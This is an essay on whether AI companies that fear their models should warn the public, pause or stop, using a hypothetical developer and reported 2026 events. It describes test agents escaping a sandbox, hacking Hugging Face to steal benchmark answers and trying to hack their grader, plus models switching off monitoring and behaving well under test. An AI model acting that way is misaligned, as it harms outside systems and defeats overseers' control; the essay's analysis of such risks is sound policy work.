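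Psychologists have found that listeners notice when a speaker stands to gain. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, students read an argument from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal about how much power courts and prosecutors should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest. The experiment was small and did not involve AI, but it suggests that people can believe even a speaker they distrust if the message is plainly against the speaker's interest.

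A Pew Research Center survey published in 2025 found that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Baker blames Amodei for making the public more negative about AI. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that Amodei's warnings are advertising, although they could conceivably impress corporate buyers while frightening everyone else.

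Amodei agreed that the public's view of AI was a serious problem, but he attributed it to a longstanding "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that an advertisement promising to cure cancer would look deceptive and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". Until then, he thought, honesty about risks would harm trust no more than ignoring them, and might harm it less. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it.

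A sincere warning can also be useless. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, accepts that AI systems may hack their way out of their containers, but he calls the disaster scenarios in the press "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they point to no realistic change in policy. Butterick is a lawyer in several lawsuits against AI companies, so he has his own interests.

### A warning that would answer the charge

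The promise sketched earlier for Larkfield partly answers this suspicion, because it would oblige the company to pause its own training before warning the public. Promising in advance also helps. If Larkfield had set the trigger two years earlier, critics would find it harder to claim that it timed its warning for a share sale.

Larkfield should also choose its request carefully, to answer the charge that it is seeking favourable rules. It could request a halt that expires after six months unless legislators renew it, which would invite much less suspicion than a permanent licensing system that Larkfield had helped to design. The company could promise not to sell shares or raise money during the halt, so that nobody could profit quickly from the publicity.

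The evidence should come from evaluators Larkfield cannot fire. Before any crisis, Larkfield could give them a contract it could not cancel, pay for several years of their work through an independent fund, and let them publish their conclusions without its permission. They would need to be free to say that the tests were flawed and the alarm was mistaken.

All this would be expensive, and a company short of money might not be able to afford it even if its warning were true. Even if it convinced Sacks that Larkfield was sincere, he could still oppose the halt, because he thinks it is more dangerous to let a government agency decide who may build powerful AI.

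## The view that a company that believes its own warning should stop

A company that pauses for six weeks before warning the public still plans to build the model if nobody prevents it, which the fifth camp finds absurd. In its view, if Larkfield's leaders believe their next model has a one-in-five chance of escaping human control, they should stop building it, whatever their rivals do, and tell everyone why.

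The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes this view, named it "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA, in the autumn of 2026. As he defines it, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it, and its employees should resign even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to keep going.

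A company could warn of a catastrophe and continue its work without contradicting itself if it believed that its involvement made the catastrophe less likely. But Larkfield would then have to defend that belief, which is convenient for a company that makes its money from that work.

### Closing down

In the purest version of this view, Larkfield would close. It could explain in a short announcement that AI this powerful might kill everyone, that nobody at Larkfield knows how to make it safe, and that the company refuses to be the one that builds it. Politicians who had not acted after Larkfield's briefings might reconsider if it gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars over the same danger. Other developers that say they want to slow down but cannot do so alone would also have a company to follow.

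Advocates think a shutdown would not fix everything but has better odds than the present strategy, in which companies race and do some safety research on the side. Companies already say that competition prevents them from slowing down, and it is hard to see why slowing down would get easier once their models are more valuable.

The effect of a closure depends heavily on which company closes. If a struggling developer did it, most people would assume that it had run out of money or was losing. Even if the market leader closed, a rival's chief executive could tell investors the next day that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had lost its nerve, and that his own company had a safety technique the competitor lacked. The company most willing to make such claims might then win the race.

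A milder version would have Larkfield stop training more capable models but keep selling its existing ones. It could spend the profits on safety research and campaigning for an international agreement. This would avoid some practical problems with closing, such as what happens to the models if the government demands them or another company buys Larkfield's assets.

### "Someone else will build it"

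The usual reply is that stopping only changes who builds the dangerous model. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that safety precautions are expensive, so companies can take them only if they have a lead over their competitors. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it. Mowshowitz summarises Alexander as arguing that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. On his view, most of the remaining hope then rests on careful companies reaching the most dangerous stage first, which they can't do if they have stopped.

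A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose Larkfield and its two rivals are each training a model with a 20% chance of escaping, and that without Larkfield's safety research the rivals' chance would rise to 30% each. The table gives the chance that at least one model escapes in two cases. In one, the models fail independently. In the other, they share the same weaknesses, so any flaw that lets the safest company's model escape also lets the others escape.

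| What Larkfield does | Independent failures | Shared weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| It continues | 49% | 20% |
| It stops, and the rivals' risk stays the same | 36% | 20% |
| It stops, and the rivals' risk rises to 30% each | 51% | 30% |

If the models fail independently, removing one of three dangerous models reduces the risk enough to nearly make up for the loss of Larkfield's research. Stopping would then be worthwhile if Larkfield's announcement had only about a 4% chance of persuading both rivals to stop. If the models share the same weaknesses, the announcement would need a 33% chance. "Someone else will build it" is therefore a much better argument when all the companies use similar methods, which they largely do, and when the company that stops was making the others safer.

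Nearly every company can believe that it is the most careful one. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that a plan in which the good companies race ahead and then pause has much the same result as plain racing, because both begin with people who are sure they are the good ones. He wants people to act in ways that would still be good if everyone acted like that. If all three companies in Larkfield's position each think they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, but all three keep training.

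In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander wrote that he does not want companies to skip trying for a bargain. His first choice is a pause that everyone joins, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety.

### What Larkfield would lose

Larkfield would lose evidence if it stopped, because in a year or two its newest model would be a poor guide to what its rivals were building. Its researchers could still do useful work on existing models, and might persuade other developers to give them access to newer ones. But rivals would have little reason to give access to a company that was campaigning to shut them down.

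A company that stopped developing new models might also lose researchers who would rather move to a competitor than study an old model, and it would have less influence on the rest of the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes using recruitment to try to improve other companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He thinks this works best for the leading company but works somewhat for others. A company that had stopped would attract fewer of the candidates its rivals want.

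These losses matter less if staying in the race doesn't achieve much. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) accepts that commercial success helps Anthropic influence policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But CA23 thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research, and expects that lead to last less than a month. A company would need to be very confident in its researchers to build something dangerous in exchange for so little extra research time.

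### A plan for giving up

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tried to work out when a careful developer should drop out of the AI race. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) describes what an imaginary company, Magma, should do if its only aim is to prevent extreme catastrophes, such as AI systems overpowering democratic governments. Clymer calls the paper an informal summary of a worldview rather than a polished recommendation.

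At first, Clymer would have Magma improve its models about as fast as it can, until AI makes its software research roughly three times faster. He argues that models before that point probably can't cause an extreme catastrophe, and that competitors wouldn't slow down if Magma did. Better models would also bring in money and make demonstrations of danger more convincing. Clymer makes warning the public Magma's top safety priority in this phase. He says the company should publish evidence of models misbehaving and explain plainly how bad things could get, which he thought no AI company was doing.

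After that point, Magma should always choose a coordinated pause if one looks achievable. If not, the decision depends mostly on its position in the race. A company among the leaders should stay in and aim to hand its research over to AI systems that are at least as trustworthy as its own staff. A company about to be left far behind should choose what Clymer calls "self-destruction". It would let the others overtake it, put far more of its people and computing power into safety, and perhaps campaign as hard as it can for governments to intervene. Stopping makes the campaign more credible, because officials might otherwise suspect that the company only wants the leader slowed down so it can catch up. Clymer says he holds these rules weakly.

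Larkfield is level with its rivals, which suggests staying in the race. But it can hardly hand its research over to models that switch off their monitoring. If it cannot stop them from doing so and nobody will agree to a pause, the only option left in Clymer's plan is to slow down alone and let its rivals overtake it.

One problem with this plan is that a company with little to lose by stopping will also get little attention for it. A commenter on Clymer's post guessed that if the leading developer shut down after its AI did something extremely dangerous, there might be a 15% chance that the others would listen, but expected everyone to ignore a company that was behind. The 15% is one person's guess, but it falls between Larkfield's two break-even figures, 4% and 33%, so reasonable people could use it to argue for either decision.

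### Six times fourteen days

Amodei prefers slowing down to stopping. In November 2026 he disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was nearly speechless at the 14-day figure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that nothing dangerous progresses during the waiting periods. He suspects that six is a gross overestimate, but even then humanity gains six times 14 days, or 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand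 Canyon and proposing to slow to 50, but after reading the new essay he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

Amodei called the 14 days a small first step and an experiment. He wants legislation to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not wait that long unless its competitors must do the same. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally.

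In his calculation, he counts the two-week waiting period only as a delay. But testers might use that time to discover that a model was dangerous before it began to influence its successor, which could prevent a disaster rather than postpone it. Two weeks is little time, however, to catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

### What would make a company stop

Amodei says of safe AI, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", while giving his reasons for carrying on. He calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because the benefits are great.

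It is hard to say what evidence would change Amodei's belief that safe AI is possible. One model that evades its monitoring would not refute it, and neither would ten, since the next attempt might work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, rather than arguing for it. A company could also remain certain that safe AI is possible in 20 years while doubting that anyone can manage it in the two years its rivals will allow. Whether anyone can manage it in two years is the question that matters for Larkfield, and Amodei's sentence does not cover it.

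A company that wanted to be held to such a statement could say in advance what evidence would make it stop. Larkfield might promise to stop if outside testers, using tests the company had never seen, still found models evading monitoring after three attempts to train the behaviour out. It could also promise to stop if it had no working method by a set date. Both conditions are somewhat arbitrary, and a fourth attempt might have succeeded. But without them, Larkfield's leaders could keep deciding that safety still looked possible.

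### Whether a board can make it stick

If Larkfield's board votes to stop, its staff may refuse to go along, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within five days under a reconstituted board, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Fortune (2023) reported that even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, signed the employees' letter.

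The evidence suggests that Altman's removal was not a failed attempt to shut OpenAI down, though some people remember it that way. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. OpenAI is not a neutral publisher, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, also wrote that they "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Fortune (2023) reported. In testimony covered by CBS News in 2026, she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

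Safety was still part of the background. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that people increasingly doubted whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Former directors later argued that safety concerns had made the removal necessary. The new board disputed this in an article covered by Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). The directors apparently wanted to be able to supervise the company rather than close it.

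The episode is therefore weak evidence of how staff would react to a halt over safety. It does show that a board can have the legal power to make a decision but be unable to carry it out. WilmerHale found that OpenAI's directors had acted within their discretion, but hurriedly, without warning the people who mattered most and without expecting to destabilise the company. According to a Fortune commentary (2023), the directors believed that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, but most of the staff evidently disagreed.

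Larkfield's board would have better prospects if it showed employees the test results, had told them when they joined that this might happen, and could keep paying them. It still could not prevent a rival from hiring everyone who wanted to continue.

### Warn and continue, slow or stop

The table compares three things Larkfield could do when it gives its warning. In each case, it publishes its test results and its 20% estimate. "Stop" means it stops training more capable models but keeps selling the ones it has.

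| | Cost to Larkfield | Information for the public | Likely effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn and continue | Small at first, though some customers may leave | Fresh evidence as training goes on, but reason to doubt that Larkfield believes its own estimate | They keep the same competitor and have little reason to change |
| Warn and slow | Lost time and revenue, which it may partly recover | A more believable warning, with evidence that stays fairly recent | They can match the pause at a modest cost, or use it to get ahead |
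| Warn and stop | Its place at the frontier, many of its staff and eventually most of its revenue | The most believable warning, but ageing evidence | They lose a competitor and an excuse, and may gain its staff and customers |

Continuing is the hardest of these to defend, since Larkfield would be creating the danger it asks others to prevent. Nate Soares is not certain that building is always wrong for a company that thinks it can do so more safely than others. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he argues that such a company must also "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances.*" On that view, a company that continues has an even stronger duty to warn the public.

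Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a unilateral pause that is more than a token delay. One company would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if others do not follow. He thinks this would be easier to arrange than a pause that depends on an agreement, because the company can define it to suit its own teams. The company also avoids having to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, as it would if it had promised to pause only when others did.

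Irving's plan seems the best first step for Larkfield, because it stops the dangerous training run at once and gives the rivals a chance to respond before Larkfield has lost its staff and influence. But if the rivals have carried on and the model still has a 20% chance of escaping when the pause ends, the plan would let Larkfield resume a training run that it has just told the public could end in catastrophe. Larkfield could instead make resuming depend on the model's risk as well as on what the rivals do, and restart only if outside testers agree that the risk has fallen below a level Larkfield published before the pause.

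## Do governments and rivals act on a warning? The evidence of 2026

A company that pauses its own training and warns the public, as Irving proposes, is counting on somebody to respond before the pause ends. The best evidence so far on whether anyone would comes from the second half of 2026, when more than a thousand AI company employees, including the heads of the leading developers, said publicly that AI might soon advance too fast for people to control. Many asked the US government for help. The effect of these warnings is hard to isolate because an alarming incident came just before them and an election came soon after.

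### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had escaped from a closed environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) later reported that the agents had hacked Hugging Face and four unnamed services. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

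Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test and realised that its own models were responsible. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed that the threshold was crossed when Nolan wrote.

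The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but the agents' behavior alarmed Amodei. In his account, they acted as a fanatically devoted collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them.

On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that is right, the earliest warnings were private and did not prevent the hacking.

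### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models. By September 9 there were more than 1,300, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

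The signatories feared that AI systems that build other AI systems would improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, SiliconANGLE reported. They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

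She found the wording careful and slightly vague. Larkfield's promise specifies an action and gives officials six weeks to take it. But a government could meet the July request by funding research for several years, so it would be hard to say at any point that Washington had refused.

OpenAI's part in the drafting may help explain why the statement required nothing of the company. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives most of the credit to two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

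Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that to survive, people must coordinate to slow the race. His colleague Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

### One week in September

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8, according to Axios and InternetUA's *OpenAI готова загальмувати розвиток ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Nolan dates his announcement to Monday. Another headline on Fortune's site that week gave September 8 as a Monday, which would explain the error.

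Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". By September 12 his post had more than 150 million views, according to InternetUA, and prominent politicians had reacted to it.

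Other researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings, but this time two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic agreed with much of what he said, under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads one of its oversight teams, wrote in a personal capacity that human extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were more concerned.

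Hubinger's number would not have surprised specialists. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of AI. But the public had rarely heard such an estimate from someone whose job was to prevent such a catastrophe. In 2024, the four signatories of *A Right to Warn* who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

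In the same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes the idea as a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rivals, who might not agree to it. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that companies should agree to slow down when necessary until the industry had common safety rules. Altman spoke at a staff meeting, so his remarks were not a public alarm, though a chief executive who addresses his whole company can expect to be quoted.

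On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. Within 6 to 12 months, he thought, such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to grow after that if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

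Amodei thought that earlier proposals for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for anyone else.
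- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic could take only the first of these steps on its own. That step would not slow anything down, but it would let outsiders verify a slowdown if one were agreed.

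*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also asked the industry to slow down at about this time. On September 14, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman said shifting focus to safety would have downsides. He thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, which is a much milder reason than preventing human extinction.

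### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected a slowdown on September 13, the day after Amodei's essay. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things he said would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also dismissed the need for new rules, saying that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

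Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump saw AI mainly as a contest with China, and that he and his allies regarded the warnings as overblown or self-serving. Congress was divided and inactive, and Garekar thought significant safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. By Axios' estimate, around 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so almost any president would have hesitated to call for a slowdown.

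Less than two weeks later, however, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei applauded the channel, which he describes as an incident reporting hotline. If a model escaped from Larkfield, a hotline could give Chinese network operators some time to protect themselves, but it would not make either country train its models more slowly. Within a week of the summit, Trump was again rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported.

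The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Trump and six executives signed it on September 29: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Trump published the accord on Truth Social. It has one page of text and one page of signatures.

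*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and should prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all three groups and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

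The accord creates no legal requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility that the measures could eventually become law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu judged that Sacks was treating the job as done.

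The accord comes closest to the first of Amodei's three steps, since it calls for outside evaluators. But none of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which was the point of his essay. The panel in Larkfield's case voted that an order for monthly safety reports was not the halt the company had asked for. A similar panel would probably have voted that the accord was not what Amodei had asked for.

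The Trump administration had been much tougher earlier in the year. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this prompted the administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. In June it restricted two of Anthropic's models and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which officials found had similar capabilities.

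These restrictions suggest that officials respond more readily to a model that is good at hacking than to one its own developer might lose control of. Governments already understand the threat of hacking by a hostile country or a criminal, and restricting access to the model is an obvious remedy. A loss of control involves no such enemy, and the remedy is to stop work on a technology that the president wants to lead the world in. Larkfield's warning would be about loss of control.

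### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November's midterm elections, and the new members take their seats in January 2027. Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions on AI development were building by the end of November. On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that AI could not take over its own improvement entirely, and would pace frontier development as a whole. It would set a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

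This request was more specific than the one in July, and it went to people who could write it into law. But it was still an outline. A bill based on it would have to pass both houses and then get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. By early December, governments had not imposed any of the slowdowns that the year's warnings called for.

### What the developers did

OpenAI took its most expensive measures in July and August. Immediately after the incident, it paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises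 tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, although smaller runs continued.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Staff who receive a top-priority alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a substantial running cost. But on August 28, ten days after announcing these measures, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model. Starting one model is consistent with holding back a large run on another, but it is not what most people would picture when they hear that a developer is slowing down.

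At the end of September, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September. In November it paused the release of new advanced models, and Amodei announced the 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He also announced that Anthropic was postponing the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, that no security incident had prompted it, and that the company would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading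 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman responded within hours, at least in words. He wrote that people need limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to them, and that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. He also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control over the future. A limit on intelligence would be much stronger than a two-week wait, if someone could work out how to measure intelligence. Altman cited an earlier pause in training as evidence of OpenAI's restraint. Landymore dates that pause to September, so it may have been a second pause or the summer pause misdated.

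### Twice as fast as a year earlier

On November 5, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic, estimating that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided from mid-August to late October. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it access to their models. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

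The finding supports Amodei's September warning that AI was speeding up its own development. It also shows that his company was contributing to that acceleration. It cannot show whether Anthropic's later measures worked, because the data ended in October and the training delay began in November.

A rough calculation shows how much those measures would have to offset. If Anthropic improves its models at twice last year's rate, and all progress stops during the six-week delay, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as last year in the remaining 46 weeks. To get back to last year's pace, it would have to stop for 26 weeks of the year. The delay would probably slow progress less than this calculation assumes, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits to start the next one.

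METR's estimate is also close to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which is a doubling of the rate of progress. METR found roughly a doubling on one class of tasks and attributed much, but not all, of it to AI. A panel like Larkfield's would have to argue about such evidence, which is not enough to show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

### How close anyone came to a last resort

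The table compares the main public warnings with the three conditions for a last resort.

| Warning | Catastrophic | Imminent | Governments not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 28 | Yes: AI could advance beyond human control | No date | The signatories asked for help, and did not treat it as refused |
| Coxon, September 8 | Yes: human extinction | By the end of the decade | He mainly accused the companies |
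| Hubinger and Marks, September 8 | Yes: human extinction | Within a decade (Hubinger) or a few years (Marks) | They mainly described the companies |
| Amodei, September 12 | Yes: an AI takeover of the internet, with worse to follow | Possibly within 6 to 12 months | He asked for government support, and Trump rejected a slowdown the next day |
| Altman, by September 14 | Not clearly: he stressed public confidence | No date | He backed pacing by the industry |
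| Amodei, November 30 | Yes, though he thought the right choices could make the risks very small | Urgent, but no date | He praised the hotline and asked for a new law |
| Altman, November 30 | Yes: people could lose control of the future | No date | He mainly addressed other developers |

All but one of the warnings were clearly about a catastrophe, but most were vague about when it might happen. After Coxon's post, Axios wrote that nobody was calling AI "an imminent high-level threat". It said the concern was that models were improving faster than their makers had thought possible and would soon be able to improve themselves.

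Amodei's essay, published a few days later, made that description partly out of date. If governments would need more than a year to pass and enforce a limit, a threat that could arrive within 6 to 12 months is already imminent. But he said only that such a swarm "could" exist by then, without saying how likely that was. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

His September warning therefore came nearest to a last resort, and after Trump's reply it arguably met all three conditions. A rule like Larkfield's would have set a deadline of October 24, six weeks after September 12. By then the government had produced the accord and the hotline but no limit on the pace of development, so the rule would have required a blunter warning with evidence attached. Amodei instead signed the accord and waited until after the election to ask for legislation. He may have judged correctly that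 a new Congress offered better prospects than a public quarrel with the president, but a binding promise by his company would have prevented him from making that judgement alone.

Nobody in 2026 issued the kind of warning Larkfield's promise describes, in which a developer names a model in training, estimates the chance that it will escape and publishes the tests. Trump's refusal was therefore a response to general warnings about the direction of the technology. Officials might take a specific warning much more seriously, especially from a company that had already stopped its own training run.

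### Warnings, incidents and votes

OpenAI first paused its riskiest research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, almost certainly before the July statement and well before Coxon resigned, so these warnings can hardly have caused that pause. OpenAI attributed its August measures to the incident, early evidence that Astra might be critically good at hacking, and rapid progress in its research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Nolan thinks that concern among staff also played some part, which is plausible, but the incident alone would have given OpenAI enough reason to stop and repair its defences.

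The incident also helped prompt many of the warnings. Amodei named it as one of the two things that had convinced him, and Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Without it, the warnings would probably have been fewer and milder, so it is very hard to separate their effect from that of the incident itself.

The terms the government agreed to are a better clue. Under the accord, models should not hack into other people's systems, wording that Mascellino connects to a series of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The hotline is for reporting incidents. These are sensible responses to models that have broken into outside systems, but neither provides a way to slow development down, which the warnings had asked for. The publicity probably helped bring the executives to the White House, since the accord came only three weeks after Coxon's post, but the document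 they signed there was about preventing another break-in.

Anthropic's measures are easier to connect to the warnings. Amodei promised embedded evaluators in the same essay as his warning, and he said that no incident had caused the training delay. But because the company was acting on its own chief executive's warning, its measures are decent evidence that he meant what he said and little evidence about whether anyone else was persuaded.

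The clearest change among rivals was in what they were willing to say. Altman discussed a joint pause with his staff, then publicly backed pacing, then proposed limits on superintelligence, all in under three months. Siddiqui links the start of this shift to the warnings and resignations as well as the security disclosures. But Altman told his staff he wanted rivals to slow down too, and no public agreement yet ties one company's pace to another's.

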